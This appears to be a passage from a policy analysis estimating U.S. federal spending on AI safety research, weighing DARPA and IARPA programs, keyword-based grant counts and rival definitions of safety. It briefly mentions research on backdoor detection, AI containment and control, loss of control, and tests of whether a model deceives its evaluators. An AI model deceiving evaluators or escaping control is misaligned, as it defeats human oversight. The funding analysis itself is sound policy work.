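The case for counting these programs as AI safety research is that their techniques also apply to civilian systems. A method that stops a doctored road sign from fooling an army truck also protects a civilian car. In describing GARD, DARPA used self-driving cars and recommendation systems as examples and called the problem a "safety challenge". GARD's tools are public. AI Forge's results should be public too, and its research problems include misaligned goals and human oversight.

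Counting these programs would also be more consistent. An estimator who counts all of SLES, as McAleese does, has little technical reason to exclude Assured Autonomy, which studied much the same problem as most of the first SLES grants. Likewise, the Federation of American Scientists' definition of trustworthy AI should cover GARD.

Opponents of counting these programs as AI safety research point to their military purpose. SABER's full name includes the word "battlefield", and DARPA wants AI Forge to yield containment methods that do not reduce "mission effectiveness". DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2018), part of its FY2019 budget, justified the research partly by better decisions for soldiers and partly by unmanned systems that can "operate safely with high degrees of autonomy". Safety in that sense means that a weapon or vehicle does what its commander wants, which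 does not make people on the other side of the battlefield safer.

Making autonomous weapons more reliable could also worsen the risks from advanced AI, because commanders who trust a system will use it more widely and give it more freedom. Someone concerned about loss of control might see that as a reason to leave the research out of a safety funding estimate, or even to count it as harmful. The anonymous LessWrong post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* instead calls the program a crucial step toward getting alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, into government and military use. The argument for this view is that if the armed forces are going to deploy these systems anyway, they are better off with methods for keeping them under control. The disagreement depends on how much assurance research speeds up deployment, which nobody has measured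 for these programs.

It is also unclear whether the work is safety research or just an effort to build better AI. ANSR might fail the SLES rule against projects that improve safety only through greater accuracy, since one of its main goals is to make AI more capable by helping it cope with new situations. When DARPA announced AI Forge, it quoted an NSF official as saying the program would "propel advancements in AI capabilities".

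A program's purpose matters more under some labels than others. Under AI assurance, all nine programs and AI Forge belong in the total. Under trustworthy AI, most of them still belong, although an estimator might count only half of ANSR and CLARA. Counting half of ANSR lowers the FY2025 total by $9.5 million. Under the narrow definition, AI Forge's work on control and much of its work on interpretability are strong candidates for inclusion. GARD, Assured Autonomy and Explainable AI mostly studied systems that posed no risk of loss of control, so counting them in full would be generous. BENGAL and TrojAI are harder to place. Finding hidden behavior in a model is useful whether an attacker put it there or it arose in training, but IARPA set up TrojAI to deal with attackers.

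### Published tallies and classified work

McAleese, the Federation of American Scientists, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the Center for AI Policy all omit these programs from their tallies. The official AI total includes DARPA but does not break down the agency's funding by program. It probably includes the $19 million that DARPA's budget book lists for ANSR, but does not show that amount separately.

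Classified research includes an unknown amount of additional funding. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* describes project DAT-06 as funding for classified programs that the public budget books do not explain. According to Forecast International, DAT-06 is one of two projects that receive most of the program element's funding, so it could total hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of that probably has nothing to do with AI, but even a small fraction would matter. One percent of the roughly $1.4 billion that DARPA regrouped in FY2026 would be $14 million, as much as ANSR received in FY2024.

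The public record may also be least complete for work closest to real systems. DARPA can publish the theory behind a defense, as it did with GARD, because the theory does not reveal which equipment is vulnerable. Testing a particular drone or missile for weaknesses produces results an enemy could use, so the armed forces have good reason to classify both the findings and the budget. Any total based on public documents will therefore undercount testing relative to early research.

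Forecast International notes that the Pentagon's AI office awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 and gave Anthropic, Google and xAI equivalent ones in July. Together the four contracts could reach $800 million, about 17 times ANSR's four-year budget. They cover prototypes for warfighting and office work, so an estimator should leave them out of a safety total, even though the companies may spend some of the money on making their systems more reliable.

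## Counting AI grants and contracts by keyword

Budget documents rarely describe individual projects, so some analysts use award records instead. They choose a database and a list of search terms, remove the records that matched by accident, and add up the money for the rest. Several groups have counted federal AI awards in roughly this way, but apparently nobody has published such a count for AI safety. The existing totals cover AI in general and can serve as denominators for estimating the share that goes to safety research. The problems their compilers ran into would also affect a search for safety research.

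### Four counts of AI awards

*Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), written for the Georgetown research group CSET, covers 235,692 competitive grants from 45 federal agencies. The grants started between January 2017 and May 2023, and their records come from Dimensions, a commercial database that uses proprietary software to label grants by field. Schoeberl and Dohmen counted the 19,459 grants labelled "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing" instead of searching for keywords themselves.

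The Brookings Institution, a think tank, has published three reviews of federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. The latest, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), covers September 2023 to March 2026. It counts 1,743 contracts, under which agencies had obligated $7.2 billion.

Agencies invite grant applications through notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs). For *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) collected 40,514 complete notices from Grants.gov, the government's portal for applicants, and searched them for 13 terms taken from White House guidance on AI, such as "machine learning", "generative AI" and "foundation model". The search found 633 notices, and they kept 407 after reviewing them by hand.

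The news site Quartz made an early count in about 2019 by searching the federal award database for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning", "neural network" and "predictive analytics".

| Count | Records searched | Period | AI awards found | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoeberl and Dohmen | Grants in Dimensions | 2017 to May 2023 | 19,459 | About 8% of all grant funding |
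| Denford and colleagues | Federal contracts | September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion obligated |
| Bateyko and Levy | Funding notices | 2009 to 2024 | 407 notices | No total |
| Quartz | Federal award records | 2003 to about 2019 | Nearly 1,500 | Nearly $1 billion |

None of the four separates safety from other AI research. Schoeberl and Dohmen write that someone still needs to examine which AI topics each agency funds. Bateyko and Levy mention a 2024 State Department program to reduce the risks of AI-enabled chemical design, which fits the narrow definition of AI safety well. But they did not count such programs, because they were studying agencies' rules on how grant holders use AI.

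These counts also omit several of the main safety funders. Bateyko and Levy excluded defense and intelligence agencies, and their data lack NSF and NIH, probably because both post their notices elsewhere. Schoeberl and Dohmen do not list IARPA as a funder, so their data may omit its TrojAI program.

### Which total to divide by

Schoeberl and Dohmen found about 3,200 AI grants a year from 2017 to 2022, with no upward trend, whereas Denford and colleagues report that contract obligations rose by 966 percent between the second and third Brookings reviews.

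Part of that rise comes from the third review covering a longer period than the second. By Denford and colleagues' dates, the second review covers 20 months and the third covers 30, so obligations grew from about $405 million a year to $2.9 billion a year, a factor of seven instead of nearly 11. However, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), which is the second review, says that its new contracts came from a single year, which would make the factor about four.

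GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) estimates that AI contract obligations totaled $5.6 billion over three years and grew only 6 percent. Brookings counted $675 million for a period within those years. GovWin's total may be higher because it includes spending under older contracts, which Brookings leaves out of each new review, or because it counts AI contracts whose descriptions never use the term.

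Brookings also reports the potential value of the contracts it counts, which is what agencies could spend if they used every option and ordered up to every ceiling. For the latest period, this is $91.8 billion, nearly 13 times the obligations. Using potential value instead of obligations as the denominator would therefore make the safety share about one-thirteenth as large.

Most of the potential value in the second review came from contracts with no funds obligated yet. Larson and colleagues counted 226 such contracts with a ceiling of $15 million each and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million each. Those ceilings add up to $4.14 billion, or 91 percent of the $4.56 billion total.

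Even the obligations are a poor denominator for calculating safety research's share of federal AI funding. The Department of Defense accounts for 98.9 percent of the latest potential value, and the contracts include purchases of AI products and services. The total would also omit SLES, because NSF makes most of its awards as grants.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), estimates that AI grants and contracts together totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. For research, the official NITRD total is usually the better choice because it also covers work that agencies do in their own laboratories.

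The Quartz figure is much too low to use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counted research projects by keyword at 13 funding agencies in several countries and found nearly $3.6 billion of AI funding in 2019 alone, according to ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank. The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* attributes over three-quarters of the funding it found from 2001 to 2019 to NIH and NSF, which implies at least $2.7 billion from those two agencies over that period. Quartz found less than $1 billion for the whole government over about 16 years. It acknowledged that its listing was incomplete because agencies report on different schedules. The OECD also searched project abstracts with a much longer list of terms.

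### What keywords wrongly catch

The most frequent vendor in the first Brookings review, *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, was a spaceflight contractor called a.i. solutions. The review counted 56 of the company's contracts with NASA and 10 with the Department of Defense. SpaceNews describes a $95 million NASA contract for navigation, trajectory control and mission design, and a.i. solutions announced another, worth up to $387.6 million, to support rocket launches.

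AI Signal Research was also among the most frequent vendors. SpaceNews reported that NASA chose the company for up to $39 million of work at its Marshall Space Flight Center, which included human resources, public exhibits and media relations.

The simplest explanation is that the search matched "AI" in the companies' names, though these reports do not show which contracts Brookings counted, and either company may have done some AI work. The effect on the totals could be large. Larson and colleagues list 69 contracts for a.i. solutions in the first period, about 15 percent of the 472 in their restated data. They also name AI Signal Research as the top firm of that period. Only one vendor then had contracts worth more than $50 million. If they ranked firms by value, that vendor was AI Signal Research, and it accounted for at least 14 percent of the $355 million in potential value.

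The first review counted 663 contracts and more than $1 billion in its main category. For the same period, the second review gives 472 contracts and $261 million in obligations, without explaining the change. Brookings may have removed duplicates or false matches, although the second review still included a.i. solutions.

A keyword search for safety research would also return unrelated projects, because agencies use the word "safety" for many things. Bateyko and Levy found a NIST notice offering money for AI that helps public-safety first responders identify common objects at an emergency site. A search for "artificial intelligence" and "safety" would return this notice, even if limited to NIST, the home of the AI Safety Institute. A project that used machine learning to spot hazards on building sites would also match. Both use AI to protect people from dangers such as fires or falls, rather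 than studying how to make AI safe.

Some notices match keyword searches because they forbid AI. In a 2024 notice on treating water pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning. The Library of Congress barred grant holders from using generative AI to produce educational materials. Bateyko and Levy kept such notices because they were studying restrictions, but a spending count should exclude them.

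Adding up the money under the other notices would also overstate research funding. Only 184 of the 407 were mainly for AI research or building AI tools. Another 108 funded education and training, 109 only suggested AI as a way to reach other goals, and six promoted business partnerships.

### What keywords miss

Many researchers who work on making AI reliable never use the phrase "AI safety". One branch of this work is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system cannot behave in certain ways. A keyword search can easily miss it, as three NSF grants show.

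UC Santa Barbara's *Bultan and Ding* describes a $750,000, four-year grant to develop methods for building "dependable and safe" neural networks. George Mason University lists a grant for a tool that verifies deep neural networks, and CPS-VO's *Scalable Formal Verification of ANN controlled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a project on self-driving vehicles and other machines controlled by artificial neural networks (ANNs). The table shows whether their titles, and the title of Cornell's 2025 grant on generative models, contain terms from two of the published lists.

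| Title | Quartz's terms | Bateyko and Levy's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable and Quantitative Verification for Neural Network Analysis and Design | Found | Missed |
| CAREER: NeuralSAT: A Constraint-Solving Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks | Found | Missed |
| SHF: Small: Scalable Formal Verification of ANN controlled Cyber-Physical Systems | Missed | Missed |
| Controlling Generative Models | Missed | Missed |

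None of the four titles contains "safety", "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so a title search using Brookings' terms would miss them all. Searching abstracts would help, since Quartz's list would catch "Artificial Neural Networks" in the third project's abstract, but a search for "AI safety" could still miss that project. Hand sorting, as in the Federation of American Scientists' study of NSF grants, removes false matches but cannot recover grants the search missed.

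Adding "neural network" to a keyword list can also bring in neuroscience awards, because biologists use the phrase for networks of nerve cells. Quartz's total may include some of them.

### Gaps in the spending records

Even a good list of terms misses relevant records when they contain too little text. Bateyko and Levy compared the full text of their 407 notices with the short summaries on Grants.gov. Only 68 of the summaries, or 17 percent, contained any of the same terms.

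They then searched USAspending.gov, the government's public spending database, for the programs behind their FY2024 notices. The search covered 31,508 transactions under 55 program listings. In 19 of the 55, no transaction mentioned AI. They interpret this cautiously, since an agency can invite AI projects and receive none. Still, the notices led them to likely AI funding that a search of the spending records alone would have missed.

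A keyword search can miss federal money spent on AI. Some housing officials used crime-prevention grants from the Department of Housing and Urban Development to buy security cameras, which they used for facial recognition. Neither cameras nor facial recognition appears in the spending records.

*Tracking Taxpayer Dollars*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reviewed 2.4 million FY2024 transactions from the 60 largest domestic assistance programs and found that almost 97 percent reused a description from another transaction. Among grants, 29 percent had a unique description. The programs include Medicaid and mortgage insurance, where repeated wording matters less, and research awards are probably better described. But an estimator cannot assume that a record describes the specific project that was funded.

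Some awards are missing from USAspending.gov altogether. Arkin (2026), in *Federal Information Transparency*, testified for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. He identified $77.5 billion in "other transaction" agreements from FY2021 to FY2025 that the Department of Defense had reported to a different federal system but not to USAspending.gov. The White House budget office advises agencies to report these agreements according to the type of award they most resemble, while the Treasury believes agencies should not report them at all. DARPA offers CLARA awards only as other transaction agreements, so a search of USAspending.gov could miss the entire program.

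Arkin also describes poor data on subawards, the money a recipient passes on to other organizations. GAO estimated that about 70 percent of the second-phase awards in two small-business research programs involved a subcontractor or consultant, but only 10 percent of those it checked had any subaward information on the site. One record listed a subaward of $1 quintillion. AI Forge's payments to universities are subawards, so they may be missing too.

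Contract data also have quality problems. Agencies reported about $755 billion in FY2024 obligations to the main federal procurement database, according to GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency*. Only 36 of the 70 agencies submitting data in 2023 certified its quality, according to FEDweek's *Much Data on Agency Procurements Missing or Incomplete, GAO Says*.

### Requirements for a repeatable safety count

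The OECD's method is a good starting point because others can repeat it. The team combined two existing lists of AI terms and used a language model to find words that appear in similar contexts, first in AI journals and then in the funding databases. They removed the most ambiguous words and divided the rest into core and non-core terms. A project counts as AI research if its abstract contains one core term, such as "machine learning", or two non-core terms, such as "neural network".

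The same rule could work for AI safety. "AI alignment" could be a core term, but "alignment" would need a second term beside it, because geneticists align DNA sequences. "Verification", "robustness" and "safety" would also need one. Anyone making such an estimate should publish the full list of terms, the database searched, the search date and the rule for combining terms.

A keyword count also needs two hand-checked samples, one of the awards that matched, to measure wrong inclusions, and one of the awards that did not, to measure missed awards. Bateyko and Levy's review serves as a check for wrong inclusions. They rejected 226 of 633 matches, or 36 percent, but did not sample the notices that failed to match. Schoeberl and Dohmen read 200 grants drawn from the whole database and judged the field labels reliable enough for their purpose, but published no error rates. A sample of that size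 would contain only about 17 AI grants, and perhaps one or none on safety.

In an invented example, a year has 3,200 AI grants and the safety terms match 200 of them. Readers check 100 of the matches and find that 60 are about safety, which implies 120 correct matches. They also read 300 of the 3,000 unmatched grants and find that six, or 2 percent, are about safety, which implies 60 missed grants. Correcting for both error rates gives an estimate of 180 safety grants.

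The raw count of 200 is close to the corrected estimate of 180 only because 80 wrong inclusions roughly offset 60 omissions. With other search terms, the errors might not cancel. The corrected estimate is also uncertain, because finding six missed grants in a sample of 300 is consistent with anything from about 20 to 130 missed grants overall. That puts the total between roughly 140 and 250, before allowing for error in the sample of matched grants. Narrowing the range would mean reading many more of the unmatched grants. Estimating funding would also require repeating the calculation in dollars, since the award to one missed institute could exceed dozens of small grants combined.

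The OECD's approach could also cover records that outsiders cannot see. The OECD can send its code to a funding agency, which runs the search on its own confidential files and returns only the results. If IARPA agreed to run the search, it could report a safety total without naming any projects.

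## How the total changes with the definition

The published estimates are hard to compare because they count different money in different years. FY2024 is the best year for comparing them because it is the only year in which NSF budgeted for new SLES grants while Congress also funded the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The FY2024 total rises from $10 million to between $76 million and $185 million as the definition of safety widens.

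### FY2024 under wider definitions

The table gives totals in millions of dollars. Each row replaces the one above it, so the rows should not be added together.

| What the total includes | FY2024 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SLES | 10 | Published, as NSF's planned amount |
| SLES and AISI | 20 | Calculated from two published figures |
| AISI and NSF grants mainly on robustness and safety | 31–48 | Calculated, using a share from FY2018 to FY2022 |
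| AISI and NSF grants mainly on any part of trustworthy AI | 44–105 | Calculated, using shares from FY2018 to FY2022 |
| The same, plus DARPA and IARPA assurance programs | 76–185 | Calculated, partly from assumed budgets |
| All federal AI research, which nobody should call safety spending | 3,911 | Published |

The NSF amounts are NSF's planned AI spending multiplied by the shares that the Federation of American Scientists found. The low ends use only the $342.2 million at CISE, the directorate that the Federation sampled. The high ends use NSF's whole $635.7 million, which assumes that the other directorates fund safety at the same rate. For robustness and safety, 6 percent of those budgets is $20.5 million and $38.1 million. For trustworthy AI as a whole, the range is from 10 percent of the smaller budget to 15 percent of the larger. AISI adds as much as $10 million in each case.

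Once the total includes the NSF shares, SLES is not added separately, because it is an NSF program and would be counted twice. Leaving it out could undercount the funding, though. The grants behind the Federation's 6 percent figure predate SLES, so that figure may cover only NSF's general programs. If SLES were added to that share, the low end for robustness and safety would be about $40 million instead of $31 million.

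Applying the FY2018 to FY2022 shares to FY2024 also assumes that NSF's mix of research stayed the same. The new trustworthy-AI institute, TRAILS, should have raised the safety share. New spending on shared computing, such as the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, should have lowered it, because the Federation classed computing resources as capabilities. Nobody has measured the net effect.

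The trustworthy-AI total leaves out several agencies. NITRD (2026) reports $41.6 million for core AI at NIST in FY2024, so NIST had about $32 million for AI work besides AISI, some of it on trustworthiness. The nuclear security arm of the Department of Energy, which planned to test AI systems for weaknesses, had $60.0 million for core AI. No published figure shows how much of either sum went to safety.

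### The defense programs in FY2024

Adding DARPA and IARPA is the least certain step, because only one of the programs has a published budget for the year. The table breaks down the $32 million to $79 million, in millions of dollars.

| Program | FY2024 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ANSR | 14.0 | DARPA's budget book |
| ASIMOV | 5.0 | DARPA's request |
| GARD and Assured Autonomy | 13–18 | Inferred from budget falls as they ended |
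| AIQ, TrojAI and BENGAL | 0–42 | Unknown; the high end assumes each cost as much as ANSR |
| Total | 32–79 | |

ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) tests how well autonomous weapons follow the Pentagon's safety and ethics principles. According to Defense One's *The big AI research DARPA is funding this year* (2024), DARPA requested $22 million for it in March 2024, up from $5 million the year before. That request was for FY2025, so the $5 million belongs to FY2024. Reading the article's "this year" as FY2024 would overstate the program's FY2024 figure by $17 million.

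DARPA's core AI request fell by $32.8 million because five programs ended, including GARD and Assured Autonomy. Splitting that drop equally among the five gives about $13 million for these two. The National Science and Technology Council also attributes a $21.0 million drop in DARPA's request for large-scale data management to the end of four programs, including GARD. Adding a quarter of that drop for GARD would bring the total for the two programs to about $18 million. Both estimates may be too low, because ANSR and ASIMOV were growing at the same time and would have offset part of the decline.

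DARPA reported no AI crosscut for that year, so whatever GARD received under data management seems to fall outside the official AI total, even though GARD was entirely about defending AI. The official figure is therefore not a perfect outer limit for safety research, even setting aside IARPA and classified work. The gap is small, since even the $185 million at the top of the widest safety estimate is less than 5 percent of the official figure.

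### Accounting choices with the definition held fixed

People who agree on what counts as safety can still get different totals. The baseline here counts AISI and the CISE grants that are mainly on trustworthy AI. Using 12.5 percent, the middle of the Federation's range, gives $42.8 million for CISE and $52.8 million in total. The table changes one choice at a time from this baseline and ranks the choices by how much they change the total.

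| Rank | Change | Effect, $ millions | Effect, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the $50 million requested for AISI in March 2024 instead of the $10 million Congress provided | +40.0 | +76 |
| 2 | Count SLES and TRAILS at their announced totals of $20 million each instead of $10 million and $4 million a year | +26.0 | +49 |
| 3 | Count grants partly about trustworthy AI in full instead of leaving them out | +18.8 | +36 |
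| 4 | Take out the donor's quarter of SLES | −2.5 | −5 |

The $50 million request was for FY2025, but it is easy to count toward 2024 by mistake. The White House published it in the same month that Congress settled AISI's FY2024 funding, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Commerce Department "would get" the money. Counting requests does not change AISI's FY2024 figure, because the senators requested the same amount that Congress set as the ceiling.

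Counting draft bills can also add money that agencies never receive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking AI Provisions in FY 2024 Appropriations Bills* lists $20 million in a House bill for NSF research on explaining AI, roughly three times what the Federation's 2 percent share implies for interpretability at CISE. The Senate's bill included a $68 million increase for NIST, but NIST's laboratory funding fell by $33 million.

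Requests can also be too low. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress gave all five agencies in its review more than the President requested for FY2026. NITRD adds that actual spending on computing research tends to exceed requests in high-priority areas, because agencies receive and fund more proposals than they expected. An estimate based only on requests would therefore overstate AISI's budget in FY2025 and understate much other research in FY2026, distorting the trend between the two years.

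Using program totals nearly always raises an estimate. Spreading SLES funding over the years in which researchers do the work lowers the FY2024 total by $6.7 million. Counting half the money from grants partly about trustworthy AI, as a compromise, adds $9.4 million. The donor's contribution changes the total least, by $2.5 million. NSF's budget figures may already leave it out, in which case including it would raise the total by that amount.

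The ranking holds for civilian programs but becomes a near tie when defense programs are included. Using program totals would add $58.6 million altogether, including $32.6 million for ANSR, the difference between its four-year total and its FY2024 budget. The later request for ASIMOV would add $17 million to the AISI difference, bringing it to $57 million.

The total also depends on which edition of the National Science and Technology Council's supplement an estimator uses, a choice that is easy to overlook. The 2024 supplement put NSF's FY2024 AI funding at $602.6 million, while the 2026 edition puts it at $824.9 million. Applying 12.5 percent to all of NSF's AI funding would give $75 million with the first figure and $103 million with the second. The $28 million difference is slightly larger than the effect of using program totals for SLES and TRAILS.

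Making all the upward choices in the ranking would raise the total from $52.8 million to about $138 million. Spreading SLES over its grants and removing the donor's share would lower it to about $45 million. Accounting choices can change this total by a factor of three, while moving from SLES alone to the widest safety definition changes it by a factor of eight to 18. Accounting matters more when the definition is narrow. For SLES and AISI alone, using the $50 million request would triple the total from $20 million to $60 million.

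### Whether any published tally reaches billions

No published tally appears to put federal spending on AI safety research itself in the billions. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* has one of the larger estimates of government spending, $100 million to $200 million for governments worldwide in 2025, including NIST's standards work, Britain's institute and military research. Its total for all funders is $700 million to $1.25 billion, but that includes $400 million to $700 million that AI companies spend on their own research. The source is an unsigned wiki page, so it is weak evidence for any of these numbers.

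Larger figures do circulate, but they measure something else.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $2 billion | DARPA's AI Next campaign, over several years |
| $3.1 billion | The FY2024 request for all federal AI research |
| Over $3 billion | The FY2025 request for AI development, testing and integration |
| $32 billion | A target for all federal AI research |
| $90.7 billion | The most the Department of Defense could spend under its AI contracts |

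Of these figures, only the one for AI Next covers a program with a substantial assurance component, but most of that campaign aimed to make AI more capable. Forecast International quotes the campaign's stated purpose as "pioneering the next generation of AI algorithms and applications".

The $3.1 billion is the easiest to mistake for safety spending. It is the whole AI research request, $1.9 billion for core AI and $1.2 billion for the crosscut, but ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, reported it from a federal document titled *2020–2024 Progress Report: Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence R&D*. IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal* mentions the following year's $3 billion immediately after saying that the budget included items to promote "the responsible development of AI", so someone skimming it could think the money was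 for that purpose.

The same budget contained $300 million in mandatory funding, which The Washington Times called AI research money and IAPS described as money for agencies' AI-related responsibilities. IAPS's description would also cover non-research work, such as writing rules for an agency's own use of AI.

The $32 billion is a target that the National Security Commission on AI, a panel that advised Congress and the President, set for AI research in general. SCSP (2024) cites it to argue that federal spending is far too low. The defense contract figure is from Denford and colleagues, who found that the potential value of the Defense Department's contracts for AI products and services rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2024 and $90.7 billion in 2026. These values are ceilings on what the department can buy.

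Safety research would have to make up 26 percent of the official AI total to reach $1 billion in FY2024. The highest share in the Federation's study of NSF is 18 percent, and that includes grants only partly about trustworthy AI. Applying that share to every federal agency gives only about $700 million. This assumes that medical and agricultural AI research has as much safety content as computer science.

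Even advocates of a large increase have proposed less than $1 billion. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, suggests that agencies could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research money into assurance and security. Based on the FY2024 total, that is $196 million to $391 million. Adding all of it to the top of the widest estimate would still have given a total under $600 million.

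Secondary sources sometimes use a rounder upper limit. University of Chicago's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority* says that all federal spending on AI research is "well under $4 billion" a year. Newer official figures are just under $4 billion for FY2024 and $4.2 billion for FY2025. These figures leave out classified research, which could in principle bring the safety total to $1 billion, but only if it included several hundred million dollars of safety work. No public evidence points to spending on that scale.

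### The case for the narrow definition

The narrow definition covers money that goes to preventing the worst outcomes from advanced AI. McAleese uses it to help people find funding for that work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) used a similar test to set research priorities. They asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security by how much solving each area's main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as AI causing more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The researchers also rated whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. They could skip any area they did not know well, and 53 of the 515 people invited took part.

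The best argument for this definition is that a broader total could look adequate even if work on deception received almost nothing. Removing bias from a lending model may be worth the money, but it does not produce a test for whether a model deceives its evaluators. The distinction matters to a funder because the two kinds of research need different people and equipment, and an oversupply of one does little for the other.

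The definition also changes which programs look important. In the survey, six of the ten highest-rated areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, including tests of whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons. AISI's work is closer to this than most SLES grants are. If the second round of SLES had the same mix as the first, about a fifth of its money went to generative AI. Counting only that fifth and all of AISI's budget gives roughly $12 million for FY2024, instead of $20 million. Some of NSF's general grants would also qualify, but nobody has sorted them this way.

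Critics can reply that the boundary is less clear than it sounds. A failure in software that controls an electricity grid could easily cost $10 billion, so the SLES project on power systems might meet the survey's criterion of severe harm but not one based on loss of control. The survey also lists ordinary security engineering, such as controlling access to a model. The experts surveyed rated several such areas as important but too large for $10 million to make a difference.

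The ratings come from few people. The area with the highest overall score, predicting what abilities emerge as models grow, received three ratings for importance and four for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues therefore present their results as directional. An estimator who used such ratings to decide which grants to count would be basing a dollar total on a few people's opinions.

The usefulness of basic research often becomes clear only later. Work on keeping a small learning system within safe limits might turn out to help with much more capable ones, but a narrow count made today would leave it out. Those who favor a narrow count reply that this reasoning could justify counting nearly any computer science research.

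### The case for trustworthy AI

The main strength of "trustworthy AI" as a measure is that it is the government's own term. The Federation of American Scientists used it to ask whether NSF's grants matched official statements that trustworthiness was a priority. A narrower definition would be an unfair test, because NSF never promised to spend its money only on severe risks. The broad definition also covers harms that people already experience, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

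Defining safety research by its technical aims also makes an estimate easier for other people to repeat, which is useful even if the definition is not ideal for every purpose. Readers can usually tell from an abstract whether a grant aims to make a system more robust or easier to interpret. Deciding whether the same grant reduces the chance of a catastrophe requires a theory of how the catastrophe would happen, and experts disagree about that.

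An official label can expand or disappear for political reasons. The trustworthy-AI label expanded enough for one progress report to put $3.1 billion under it, and has since started to disappear. In its 2024 supplement, the National Science and Technology Council described federal AI research as including "ethical, legal, and societal implications" and "ensuring safety and security". The equivalent passage in the 2026 edition includes "AI security and resilience" and does not mention ethics. An analyst who tracked the official label would record a sharp fall in trustworthy-AI funding between the two editions, although research on interpretability and control continued under the new heading.

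Agencies also define "trustworthy" differently. NIST includes privacy and fairness among the properties of a trustworthy system. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, the research institute's description of its part in DARPA's ANSR program, gives DARPA's definition for that program, which requires robustness to deliberate disturbances, among other things. A drone could meet that definition without anyone having considered privacy. Adding NSF's trustworthy-AI grants to DARPA's programs therefore combines two different standards.

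### The case for AI assurance

Defense agencies use assurance to ask whether they can rely on a system. Kraprayoon asks the same about hospitals, banks and other civilian users. He argues that unreliable AI slows adoption, and cites a poll in which only 32 percent of Americans said they trusted AI. He says companies will fix failures that customers notice, such as a rude chatbot or a crashing car, but have less reason to pay for research on unexpected abilities in large models, on protecting AI systems from foreign governments, or on what happens when many AI agents interact.

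This argument has political advantages over the narrow one because it presents safety research as a condition for using AI more widely, which appeals to people who worry mainly about competition with China. Kraprayoon proposed a research consortium led by DARPA and NSF, and the two agencies launched AI Forge a year later with a similar structure. An estimate that excluded research labeled "assurance" would miss AI Forge, which fits the narrow definition better than most of SLES does.

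Opponents answer that much of this research serves military aims. ASIMOV, for example, tests weapons against the Pentagon's principles, so a weapon could pass and still worry people who object to autonomous weapons in general. In the same request that covered ASIMOV, DARPA also asked for $13.8 million for software that would let ordinary remotely piloted drones operate on their own, according to Defense One.

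The definition also has no clear limit once it includes security. Kraprayoon counts the protection of computer hardware, supply chains and the files that contain a trained model. The official figures show $151.1 million of AI work within cybersecurity programs in FY2024, about twice the high estimate for the DARPA and IARPA programs. That money pays for both securing AI and using AI to defend ordinary networks, and agencies do not report the two separately. An estimator who counted security would therefore have to either omit the whole sum or include work unrelated to safety.
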